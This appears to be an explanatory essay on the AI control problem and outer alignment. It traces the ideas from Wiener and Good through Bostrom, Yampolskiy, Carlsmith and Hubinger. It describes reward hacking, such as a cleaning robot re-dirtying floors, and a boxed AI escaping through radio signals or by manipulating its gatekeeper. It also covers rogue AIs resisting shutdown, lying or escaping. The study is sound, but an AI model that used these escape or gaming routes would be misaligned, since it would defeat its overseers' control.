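# The Control Problem and Outer Alignment: What They Mean, How They Relate, and Whether Safety Must Be Guaranteed Indefinitely

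## The origin of the worry and the ideas needed to state it

The control problem is the question of how people can remain safe from machines more capable than themselves and still benefit from them. Outer alignment is the narrower question of whether the objective engineers train a machine on matches what they want it to do. Both terms belong to the study of artificial intelligence (AI), but the worry behind them is older than either term. Three mathematicians, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, expressed it between 1951 and 1965, when it was still notable for a learning machine to play checkers well.

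### A robot that collects dirt

Suppose an engineer builds a robot to vacuum floors and scores it by weighing the dirt in its bin each evening. The owner wants a clean floor, but the engineer uses weight because it is easier to measure than cleanness. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), points out that a clever enough robot will carry dirt into the house every morning and vacuum it up again.

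If the house gathers 200 grams of dirt a day and the robot earns one point for each gram it vacuums up, it earns 200 points by cleaning the house once. If it then empties its bin onto the carpet and vacuums up the dirt again, and does this four times, it earns 1,000 points in total, but the floor is no cleaner.

Researchers have a term for each part of this case. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which for the robot are its wheels and brushes. An agent need not be conscious, and they are willing to treat even a clock as a very simple one. An objective is the result the agent's actions should bring about. A reward function turns the objective into numbers by scoring each step. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does next, given what it has perceived. Training adjusts the policy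 over many trials so that it collects more reward.

In symbols, if r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the aim of training is a policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the general arrangement, in which people fix the objective and the machine does the rest, the standard model of AI. Systems that learn from labelled examples fit it too. Their designers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the system's answers fall from the right ones, and training pushes the loss down.

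The score is outside the agent. Russell and Norvig leave the performance measure out of the agent's program because outside observers apply it. Similarly, in training, the reward shapes the policy without becoming part of it. Two robots with equal scores in training can therefore behave differently afterwards.

The weight of dirt is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner really wants. Some proxies are harmless, but it can be surprisingly hard to tell which. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2. To avoid fractions, the owner gives one point per room. This is harmless because any set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy also has a higher true value. Even the two least valuable rooms together (2.5) are worth more than the kitchen alone (2). Now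 raise the kitchen's true value to 3. The proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom (two points) above the kitchen alone (one point), but their true values are 2.5 and 3. A robot with time for only one of those two plans will choose the worse one. The proxy is the same in both cases, so inspecting it alone can't reveal the fault. Finding the fault requires knowing the true values, which the owner adopted the proxy to avoid specifying.

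Capability, meaning how much a system can get done and over how wide a range of tasks, determines whether such a fault does any damage. An ordinary vacuum cleaner cannot empty its own bin, so scoring it by the weight of dirt it collects works well. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered an office-cleaning robot with what looks like a better objective, an environment free of messes. The robot might still cheat by disabling its own vision, covering the mess with something opaque, or hiding from people who could point out new messes. They noted that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to cheat in a dangerous way, which may be why researchers had paid the problem so little attention. Capability also has no single scale. Russell observes that a chess program plans well and remembers nothing, while a search engine does the reverse, so a machine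 can be far better than people at one activity and hopeless at another.

A robot with a faultless objective can also go wrong when the situations it meets at work differ from those it trained in, a problem usually called distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues give the example of cleaning strategies that are fine in an office but dangerous on a factory floor. They distinguish this from a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Training in factories might well fix the office robot, but more training only makes the dirt-collecting robot better at collecting dirt. Reward design remains an active topic, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook for graduate students and engineers, lists "reward design and reward failure" among its recurring topics.

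### Turing, Wiener and Good

Fear of machines is older than the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, starts a timeline of such ideas with the writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world and proposed destroying them all. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, connected the fear to machines that think and learn. He wrote that such machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

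Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* quotes a radio address of the same year in which Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that people should feel greatly humbled even if this worked. None of this is much of an argument. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) calls most thought on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative, and notes that Turing, in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

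Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, supplied more of the reasoning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine produces only what people put into it, and that people can therefore correct it whenever they like. His counterexample was the learning checkers programs of the day, which could outplay their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

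Wiener's main concern was speed. People may be able to understand any machine in principle, but only long after it has finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because the patient gets no feedback about where the limbs are. An off switch does not help someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory run to maximize productivity. The owner can stop the line at any time but still goes bankrupt, because unsaleable bottles pile up for six months before the owner learns there was a reason to stop.

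A grimmer example from Wiener can be described in the same terms as the cleaning robot. He expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch a nuclear war. They would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. The rules for winning the game are the reward function, and the country's interests are what the designers want. If the two differ, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener added that the methods of such a war change too fast for past experience to be a guide, a problem now called distributional shift.

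The sentence that later writers quote comes after a run of stories about magic that grants wishes too literally. Its subject is a machine with which people "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts so fast and so irrevocably that they lack the data to step in. Anyone who uses such a machine, Wiener warned, had better be quite sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" rather than a showy imitation of it. The sentence is a conditional:

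*If people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, then they must be sure that its purpose is the one they want.*

A machine is dangerous when people have neither a working ability to interfere with it nor well-founded confidence in its purpose. The conditional does not apply to machines that people can stop in time. If such a machine has the wrong purpose, the harm is limited to what happens before somebody notices, such as a dirty carpet in the vacuum cleaner's case. The bottle factory also shows that interfering requires a switch, knowing when to use it, and enough time to do so.

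Wiener's machines escape control because they are fast, whereas Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, described machines that would escape because they are cleverer than their operators. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

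People who quote the passage often drop the proviso, as a writer for Gizmodo pointed out. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was an enthusiast, so it is strange that he explained the proviso so little. Under the proviso, the machine itself would tell people how to control it. It has to be docile before anyone has that method, so its docility has to come from the way people build it.

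Good had made the same point in 1959, writing in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 Good had also explained why Turing's remedy might fail. A machine that advises its owners could recommend who should operate it, favouring older people with no fear of losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Later it could replace the operators with robots, leaving nobody to cut the power. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. The scenario is not evidence that a machine would behave this way. It also assumes that the machine would act to keep itself running, which needs a separate argument.

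### From one sentence to two problems

The first half of Wiener's sentence, about a machine people cannot interfere with, became the control problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Russell each later defined. The second half, about the purpose put into the machine, became the problem of specifying the objective. A 2019 paper named the version of this problem that arises in training "outer alignment". Russell makes a similar division in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, but he traces the control problem to Good's intelligence explosion and only the question of purpose to Wiener.

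For decades it was reasonable to dismiss this worry because nobody knew how to build such machines. Burden recalls that Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, put two later believers in runaway machine progress at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. The worry is harder to dismiss now. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians verified it by computer. People still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model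 capabilities are improving rapidly*, find fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research itself, the activity on which Good's argument depends.

Wiener asked people to be "quite sure" of a machine's purpose but didn't say how sure, or for how long. Russell specified a duration in 2022, writing that once machines surpass people, the problem is one of "retaining power, forever" over them. What do the control problem and outer alignment each require? Can people solve one without solving the other? Does a designer need a guarantee of safety with no end date, and if so, can anyone give one?

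## What the control problem is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the control problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. His definition borrows from economics, where a principal is a person who wants something done and an agent is whoever does it for them. In a summary of the relevant chapter, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a buyer who is too busy to view houses and hires an agent to find one and negotiate the price. The buyer can't tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent, who won't be living there, mostly wants the fee. Economists call this a principal-agent problem because the two have different interests and the agent knows things the principal does not.

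A project to build a superintelligence has two of these problems. Its backers, who might be a government, need the engineers to serve the backers' interests, which is hard but familiar. The project also needs the machine to serve the project's interests, which Bostrom calls the control problem. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) quotes his book as saying that the project must ensure its creation "will not harm the project's interests". Bostrom adds that any method the project relies on must be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have such an advantage over people that they cannot constrain it at all.

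### Five more definitions

*The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reprints Daniel Dewey's definition of the problem. Dewey argues that a very capable system may find that the best way to carry out its task is to take physical resources that people want for other things, and that it would be very good at getting them. If nobody has purposely built it to respect human values, people could end up with almost nothing. Dewey defines the control problem as "understanding and managing these risks". This is weaker than Bostrom's version, since a city can manage the risk of floods without ensuring that none will happen. Dewey also leaves out some dangers, such as an oppressive government using a superintelligence for large-scale violence, which he groups with autonomous weapons and unemployment as risks of AI in general.

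Gans, an economist, turned Bostrom's problem into a test. In Gans's model everybody has a certain strength, and a stronger party can take everything a weaker one owns. Suppose a person of strength s is thinking of switching on an AI, A. The person faces a control problem if three conditions hold together:

- π_A ≠ π_s, meaning that the AI and the person value outcomes differently.
- x_A > F(s), where x_A is the amount of resources that would suit the AI best and F(s) is the total held by everybody no stronger than the person.
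- s_A > s, meaning that the AI is stronger than the person.

Oddly, under Gans's condition on resources, an AI can take everything other people own without its owner having a control problem. Suppose 100 people, ranked by strength, own one unit each, and the AI's owner is 60th from the bottom. The owner and everyone weaker hold 60 units between them. An AI that does best with 80 units will, if it is strong enough, take the owner's unit along with the rest. An AI that does best with 50 can take them from the 50 weakest people and leave the owner alone. By Gans's test, that owner has no control problem, although 50 people have lost everything. Bostrom's definition is similarly limited, since it protects people outside the project only as far as the project counts their welfare among its interests.

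The party who switches on the machine could also be an AI. Gans imagines an AI built to make paperclips that could get more metal by switching on a second AI specialized in gaining power. The second AI would be more powerful and have a different goal, so the paperclip AI would face its own control problem. Gans proves that it would therefore leave the second AI off, assuming that an AI can improve itself only by employing specialist AIs with their own goals. Gans concedes that the danger to people returns if an AI can grow more powerful as a single system while keeping its original goal.

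In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell defines the control problem as whether people can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes this in a list of nearly forty definitions of the control problem and closely related problems, then merges them into the question of how people can "remain safely in control" and still benefit from an intelligence superior to their own. Yampolskiy's answer is that they can't, at least not fully. The list also includes the description of a course that Andrew Critch and others taught at Berkeley in 2018. They asked what mathematical and engineering principles would let people maintain "sufficient control, indefinitely" over entities more intelligent than themselves, and whether, before such machines go into use, anyone could offer a formal solution that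 guarantees safety.

| Definition | Which machines | Whose problem it is | What success requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | A superintelligence that is still under construction | The project building it | The machine does not harm the project's interests | Not stated |
| Dewey, 2015 | Systems far beyond people in most domains | People in general | People understand and manage the risks | Not stated |
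| Gans, 2017 | Any AI stronger than whoever switches it on | Whoever switches it on, human or AI | That party keeps its resources | Not stated |
| Berkeley course, 2018 | Entities substantially more intelligent than people | Society | Sufficient control, with a guarantee of safety before deployment | Indefinitely |
| Russell, 2019 | Machines substantially more intelligent than people | Humanity | People keep their supremacy and autonomy | Not stated in 2019; "forever" in 2022 |
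| Yampolskiy, 2020 | A superior form of intelligence | Humanity | Safety, control and benefits together | No end date |

### Where they disagree

Most of these definitions concern machines cleverer than people, but Gans's conditions mention only strength, and a machine could be strong because of what its owners have connected it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) goes further in this direction. It expresses the control problem as a gap,

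G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is how much AI systems can do that matters at time t, and C_control is the strength of the means people have for governing them. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, so the formula cannot produce a number, and the paper offers it only as shorthand. It does bring out that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or let them make important decisions. The gap can also widen while the machines stay the same, for instance if a company dismisses the staff who used to check their work.

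Yampolskiy focuses on the machine that is hardest to control, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself, reasoning that anyone who could control it could control the rest. A fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is easy to control because engineers can verify its source code and be sure of everything it will ever do. Yampolskiy's choice of the hardest case matters to the debate over whether the control problem can be solved, since a proof that nobody can control that machine would not settle whether people can control the many machines in between.

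The definitions also differ over whether one safe machine is enough. In Bostrom's version, a project needs to control only the AI it creates. Yampolskiy quotes a "global" version, due to a writer named Juliano, in which people must prevent every advanced AI from escaping control, since a single escape might be enough to endanger them. Juliano argues that the global version has no solution. Even if engineers build an AI and prove it safe, somebody else can copy the program, remove whatever makes it safe and spread the altered copy so widely that nobody can recall it. Or somebody can independently develop a comparable AI that never had any safety features and spread that. The argument establishes that no property of one program can protect people from a different program, but it assumes that the unsafe program gets out. It doesn't address whether laws, security or other AI systems could stop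 that program.

Only Yampolskiy's definition mentions benefits explicitly. Without that clause, building nothing would solve the control problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* treats safety and access to the main benefits of superintelligence as separate goals, and uses "costly non-failure" for an outcome that achieves safety but gives up the benefits. Carlsmith would accept that outcome if necessary. The second goal requires only access, so it is met even if people who could use a superintelligence to cure cancer choose not to.

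Of the six versions, only the Berkeley course's explicitly requires indefinite control, though the words "maintain" and "remain" in Russell's and Yampolskiy's suggest something similar. Carlsmith thinks a solution can be worth having without being permanent.

### Limiting what a machine can do, or shaping what it aims at

Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims to do.

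The simplest form of capability control is boxing. Engineers put the AI in a sealed room with no network connection or robotic arms, and let it communicate only through a teletype that prints "yes" or "no". They also need to line the room with metal mesh, because the AI might generate radio signals by moving electrons around inside its own processors. IEET's summary uses this example to show that a box can have holes its builders never thought of. The AI can also trick the person who types the questions and reads the answers into letting it out, though yes-or-no answers make this harder. Bostrom regards perfect isolation as practically impossible, since any contact with a human breaks it.

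One example of motivation selection is what Bostrom calls domesticity. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which examines Bostrom's methods from a software engineering standpoint, quotes the description of designers giving the system motives that "severely limit the scope of the agent's ambitions and activities". Such a machine might aim only to answer the question it is given. It might be able to reach the outside world easily but, if the designers have succeeded, would have no use for it, whereas a boxed machine may have a use for the outside world but be unable to reach it.

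The line between the classes is not always clear. Bostrom counts incentives as capability control, and one such scheme rewards an AI with tokens, secret strings of digits that it values above everything else. Its designers scale its satisfaction to a maximum of 1. The first token is worth 0.99, the next 99 per cent of what remains, or 0.0099, and so on. They also arrange for the AI to expect at least a 2 per cent chance of losing the next token if it defects (does anything other than its best for its owners), and less than a 1 per cent chance if it cooperates.

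An AI that always cooperates then expects more than 0.99 in total. One that defects now expects at most 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 from the first token. Even if it were then certain to get every later token, these would add only 0.01, for a total of 0.9802. Cooperating is therefore better, and no long-term plan can change this, because nearly all the value is in the next token.

The scheme works only if the AI believes the percentages. Bostrom points out that the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or worry that those people will fall ill or lose power, and take precautions that endanger everyone. IEET's summary describes the label "capability control" as confusing here, and the complaint is fair, because the scheme leaves the AI's abilities unchanged and depends entirely on the designers having made it want the tokens.

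*Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, reports that Bostrom considers capability control a short-term measure and thinks people will at some point want to choose the machine's motives. One reason is that the limits, like boxes, are not fully secure. Another is a dilemma that is clearest with stunting, which means running the AI on slow hardware or keeping information from it. An AI that is stunted too much is just ordinary software, but one that is stunted too little may overcome the handicap, for example by working out a great deal about the world from data its builders thought were only about peptide chemistry. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, adds that boxes and handicaps hold a machine below its full ability, so someone less careful can build an unrestricted machine that overtakes it. In this respect, capability control is like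 slowing down AI research, which helps only if people find something better in the meantime.

The same notes concede that this may be too pessimistic. I think they are right to raise the possibility that a restricted machine could be nearly as useful as a trusted one, or could at least help people reach a more stable position.

That containment is temporary is then no great objection, provided that people use the time. Brian Clegg, a reviewer quoted in the notes, doubts that containment is so hard, since people can always pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. They can cut the power, but someone first has to realize that there is a reason to do it, which was Wiener's difficulty with the off switch.

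Motivation selection could last longer than capability control, but engineers know less about how to do it. *Superintelligence Safety* judges that existing engineering practice will probably be enough for capability control, but that methods for choosing a machine's motives will be much harder to work out. According to *Superintelligence 20*, Bostrom worries that an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent human values at all, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist anyone who tries to change its motives. Designers would then have to set the machine's motives at some stage in between.

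The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the same notes quote, thinks that Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty. He argues that Bostrom's superintelligence, as a master manipulator, would have to understand what people consider moral. He therefore proposes naming some admirable people, all dead so that the machine can't influence them, and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One member of the reading group replied that the machine could rewrite the books that describe them. A more basic gap in the proposal is that a machine can understand morality without acting on it, just as a swindler can understand honesty. Davis finds it hard to see why a machine with that understanding would be difficult to make moral, but its designers would still have to get it to act on what it knows.

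"AI control" now also has a narrower meaning, which is making sure that an AI has no option of causing a catastrophe, whatever its motives. Carlsmith associates this meaning with the research group Redwood Research.

### A car told to stop

Bostrom and Dewey want people to be safe, while Russell wants them to stay in charge. These goals can conflict when a machine knows better than the person giving it orders. Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" How the car responds depends on the kind of control it is under.

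Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger orders it to, even in the middle of a highway. The passenger is completely in command, so their safety depends on whether the order is a good one. It is a bad order if a lorry is close behind, but stopping is the best thing the car could do if the passenger has seen a child in the road whom its sensors have missed.

Under implicit control, the passenger decides whether to stop and the car chooses the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. On an ordinary day this keeps the passenger both in command and safe. But with the child in the road, the few seconds the car spends looking for a good place could be fatal.

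Under aligned control, the car guesses why the passenger spoke, concludes that they probably need a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop. If the guess is right, this serves the passenger better than the earlier kinds of control. If the passenger spoke because of chest pains or a smell of burning, the guess is dangerous. Repeating the order may not help, because the car treats each shout as evidence of what the passenger wants rather than as an order to carry out.

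Under delegated control, the car needs no command. It stops at the gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy comments that the AI is in control here. The passenger may well be safe, and even healthier than under the other arrangements, but does not decide where to go.

So the passenger has steadily less command from the first car to the last, while safety rises or falls depending on whether the passenger or the car knows more about the situation. Yampolskiy's descriptions leave out whether the passenger can overrule the car, which matters for both command and safety. If a car drives to the gym unasked but turns round when the passenger says "take me home", the passenger still has the final say. The passenger loses that say when a car drives to the rest stop and ignores all protests, even though it was trying to follow an order. The right to overrule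 is most useful when passengers can tell that something is wrong, as they usually can in a car. If nobody can follow a machine's plans, people might keep the right to overrule it but never know when to use it.

Yampolskiy draws a much bleaker conclusion, that people may keep control or hand it to AI, but "neither option provides control and safety". People in control can give contradictory or malicious orders, and people who have given up control depend on whatever the AI does. The conclusion follows only if safety means perfect safety, and Yampolskiy does say that safety can't be partial where human existence is at stake. By the standards people apply to cars, the car that pulls over onto the hard shoulder provides ample control and safety. The example also raises the question of which people have control. As Yampolskiy notes, if a random user can control an AI, then its designers and the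 public don't.

### Loss of control, and power that people give away

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith defines "loss of control" in two steps. An AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, including resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or abilities, escaping from the environment it runs in, and acquiring resources without permission. A loss of control occurs when AIs go rogue on such a scale, and people and better-behaved AIs fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead.

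No single AI has to plan this. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately and keep competing with one another. Carlsmith compares them to humans, who became the dominant species without any one group coordinating it. A balance of power among AIs therefore offers little reassurance if people have no part in it.

Because the definition depends on what users and designers intended, it leaves out some disasters. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to, it has not gone rogue. If a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army and orders an invasion, the general isn't rogue for invading, though it would be if it refused to give the army back. Intentions can also be unclear. A company's written rules for its AI might imply that it should lie in a situation the company never considered, and then it is hard to say what the company intended. Carlsmith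 answers that the worst cases are seldom this unclear. If the rules turned out to imply that the AI should kill everyone, the company would reject that after a moment's thought.

The most important edge case is power that people hand over voluntarily, which for Carlsmith means without manipulation or coercion. Suppose people choose to let AI systems run the companies, the courts and the armies. The systems never seek more power than people have given them, and everybody lives well. Carlsmith does not count this as a loss of control. Bostrom's control problem is also solved, so long as the project that built the systems has suffered no harm to its interests. By Russell's definition, people have failed because they no longer have supremacy. Yampolskiy would call this a "loss of control", but he adds that such a loss need not threaten human existence and "just means we are not in charge".

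Carlsmith draws the line there partly because he thinks writers on alignment have too often conflated two questions: how to stop AIs from gaining power in ways nobody intended, and whether the world would go well if AIs held power legitimately. There is also a moral reason not to make human command part of the goal. AIs might be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, and some kinds of human control over them could then be unjust.

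Voluntary transfers fall outside the definition, but they can still do harm because they make a later loss of control easier. An AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that work more easily than one locked in a test environment, and an AI that commands the police can more easily coerce people.

It can also be hard to say whether a transfer was voluntary. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how AI could displace human government without anybody deciding that it should. People freely leave one problem to a superintelligent system because it performs better, then leave it another once its superiority there becomes apparent, and so on. The paper contrasts this with the dictators of ancient Rome, who had a limited advantage over their fellow citizens and lived in a society that could hold them to its rules. A superintelligence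 might be beyond such enforcement. On Carlsmith's definition, none of this is a loss of control as long as nobody is deceived or coerced, yet people would end up in the position Russell fears.

To hand over most of the work and still keep the final say, people would need the machine to be corrigible, which means that it accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* calls corrigibility both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, since a corrigible superintelligence "accepts constraints it could overcome". One way to get it is for the machine to value accepting constraints, which requires successful motivation selection. Another is to build constraints that hold however clever the machine is, but nobody has demonstrated any that would hold a superintelligence. A machine that is merely too weak to break its constraints is not the kind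 that Bostrom and Russell were worried about. Until someone can build constraints that a superintelligence can't break, people's control over it, like their safety, will depend on its goals.

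## What outer alignment is

The designers of a modern AI system shape its goals indirectly. They choose an objective, such as a score for good answers, and training adjusts the numbers inside the system, often billions of them, until it scores well. The objective may differ from what the designers want, and the trained system may end up pursuing something other than the objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) named the problem of closing the first gap outer alignment and the problem of closing the second inner alignment.

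"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the loss or reward function that training optimizes the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to make this objective match what the programmers want the system to do. It is called outer because the programmers are outside the machine learning system. The inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the goal the trained system uses to choose what to do, both of which are inside the machine learning system. The vacuum cleaner that carried dirt into the house had an outer alignment problem, because it pursued the score it was given but its owner wanted a clean floor.

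### A door, or something red

Hubinger and colleagues explain inner alignment with a maze example. An agent gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for anything red will therefore score the same in training. They behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, where the first agent goes to a blue door and the second goes to the red objects. The second agent may still navigate very skilfully, but it isn't pursuing the goal its designers thought they had given it.

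The designers wanted the agent to reach doors and gave it points for reaching them, so the objective was right and the failure was one of inner alignment.

The 2019 definition of inner alignment covers only what the paper calls mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search through possible plans or outputs and pick the ones that do best by some criterion they contain. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a shape that would work was done by its designer. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap in this respect. The human brain is more like a mesa-optimizer. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue goals of their own and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution only as an illustration and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

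Under the 2019 definition, a system with no internal search can't be inner misaligned, however badly it behaves in a new environment. Engineers who could reliably stop mesa-optimizers from arising would therefore have no inner alignment problem to solve, but they would still have to specify the right objective.

### From what programmers intend to what people would judge dangerous

The 2019 definition doesn't specify how small the gap between objective and intention has to be. If people want as much of X as possible, must the objective be X exactly, up to a constant? That is a very high bar. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a lower one and settled on a test of what the objective would produce if training went perfectly. An early version, which *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes, requires that all the models performing optimally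 on the loss function be "aligned with our goals". The fuller version came in November 2020, from Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*:

*An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.*

A system is intent aligned if its apparent goal, pursued without mistakes, would lead to no action that people would judge dangerous. In symbols, let L(M) be the loss of a model M and L\* the lowest loss that any model can reach. The objective is outer aligned if, for every model M,

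L(M) = L\* ⟹ M is intent aligned.

The word "every" makes this demanding. If a hundred models tie for the best score and one of them is dangerous, the objective fails, because nothing in the score would steer training away from that one. An objective that gives the same score whatever happens also fails, since all possible models are then optimal, including the dangerous ones. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a more casual version of the test, which is whether we would like the model if training really produced one that was trying to optimize this objective.

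An objective can be outer aligned by one definition but not by the other. Suppose a fraudster wants to empty pensioners' bank accounts and trains an AI with one point for every pound it transfers. The objective matches the fraudster's intention, so it is outer aligned by the 2019 definition. It is not outer aligned by the 2020 definition, because a model that performed optimally on it would rob people. Suppose instead that an engineer wants a machine to sort screws by length but mistakenly scores it on sorting them by weight. That objective doesn't meet the 2019 definition, because it isn't what the engineer wanted. It presumably meets the 2020 definition, provided that a model that performed optimally on it would do nothing worse than missort screws.

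An objective can pass the 2020 test and still be useless. A reader of Hubinger's work noted that a system limited to simple arithmetic questions would trivially count as aligned. Hubinger treats usefulness separately, as part of competitiveness, which includes whether a team could use a method and keep its lead, and whether the resulting system can do the jobs people want AI to do.

The fraudster's case also shows that the term "outer alignment" has been used for two different questions, whether the objective matches the intention and whether the intention is good. Some writers call the first "aimability" and the second "goalcraft". The first is largely technical. An engineer can work on it by comparing what the system is rewarded for with what its designer asked for, without judging whether the designer should have asked for it. The second is a moral and political question that better training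 methods won't answer. The 2019 definition covers only the first question. The 2020 definition also covers part of the second, since it rules out objectives that lead to acts people judge dangerous, but it doesn't specify which people. Most people would condemn the theft from the pensioners, but they would agree much less about an AI that decides who gets the last bed in intensive care.

### From a good objective to safe actions

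Even a perfect objective doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Hubinger set out what else is needed as a chain of implications:

1. outer alignment + objective robustness ⟹ intent alignment
2. intent alignment + capability robustness ⟹ impact alignment

People ultimately care about impact alignment, which means that the system takes no action they would judge dangerous. For example, the designers of a robot that guides people out of a burning building want everyone outside and unhurt.

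If they give the model a point for each person it brings through a door, the objective isn't outer aligned, because leading everybody into a cupboard would score as well as leading them into the street. A point for each person safely outdoors is much better, and we can assume for this example that it is good enough.

Objective robustness means that if the robot perfectly pursued the goal it appears to have, it would do nothing bad by the standard of its training objective, even in places unlike those it trained in. Suppose every exit in the training building was red. The robot may have learned to head for red things, and in the next building it leads people to a row of fire extinguishers. It lacks objective robustness even though its designers scored it correctly. If the robot has both outer alignment and objective robustness, people would be content to see it pursue its apparent goal without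 mistakes, which is what intent alignment means.

The robot can still make mistakes even if it is intent aligned. If thick smoke blinds its camera, it might lead people to their deaths down a burning stairwell while trying to reach the exit. Safe actions therefore require capability robustness as well as intent alignment. Capability robustness means that the robot remains good at pursuing its apparent goal in unfamiliar conditions.

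If the robot is a mesa-optimizer, it is inner aligned when the goal it uses in its search is a safe match for the objective, and this makes it objectively robust. A robot made up of simple habits, such as turning towards red, has no internal search, so inner alignment doesn't apply to it, but it can still be objectively robust or not. This is why Hubinger says alignment does not divide into an outer part and an inner part. Solving both gives intent alignment at most, and a system can reach intent alignment without being inner aligned.

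A flawed objective also does not necessarily produce an unsafe system. The robot that got points for any door might have learned to head for daylight instead, which would make it safer than a robot that pursued the objective it was given.

The second link is the weaker one. One critic considered a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher has a benign goal and is competent by ordinary standards, so it is unclear where the chain breaks. A defender can reply that anybody who causes a catastrophe by accident has failed to perform well at a benign goal. That preserves the implication but makes it close to true by definition, because capability robustness then includes never making a catastrophic mistake. The critic also found the notion of an apparent goal vague. Hubinger and colleagues define it as whatever objective someone would recover from the system's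 behaviour by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers the reward an agent seems to be pursuing from what it does. They admit that on this definition even a bottle cap has an apparent goal, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

### Paperclips, approval and a cup of tea

A factory owner who wants a good supply of paperclips gives an AI one point for each paperclip it makes. The owner also wants a habitable planet, so the objective doesn't match the owner's intentions and fails the 2019 definition. It would pass if the owner cared only about paperclips. It fails the 2020 definition whatever the owner wants, because a model that maximized paperclips perfectly would use up things other people need. The AI has learned its objective completely, and Hubinger classes this as a pure outer alignment failure because the objective stays wrong even with unlimited data.

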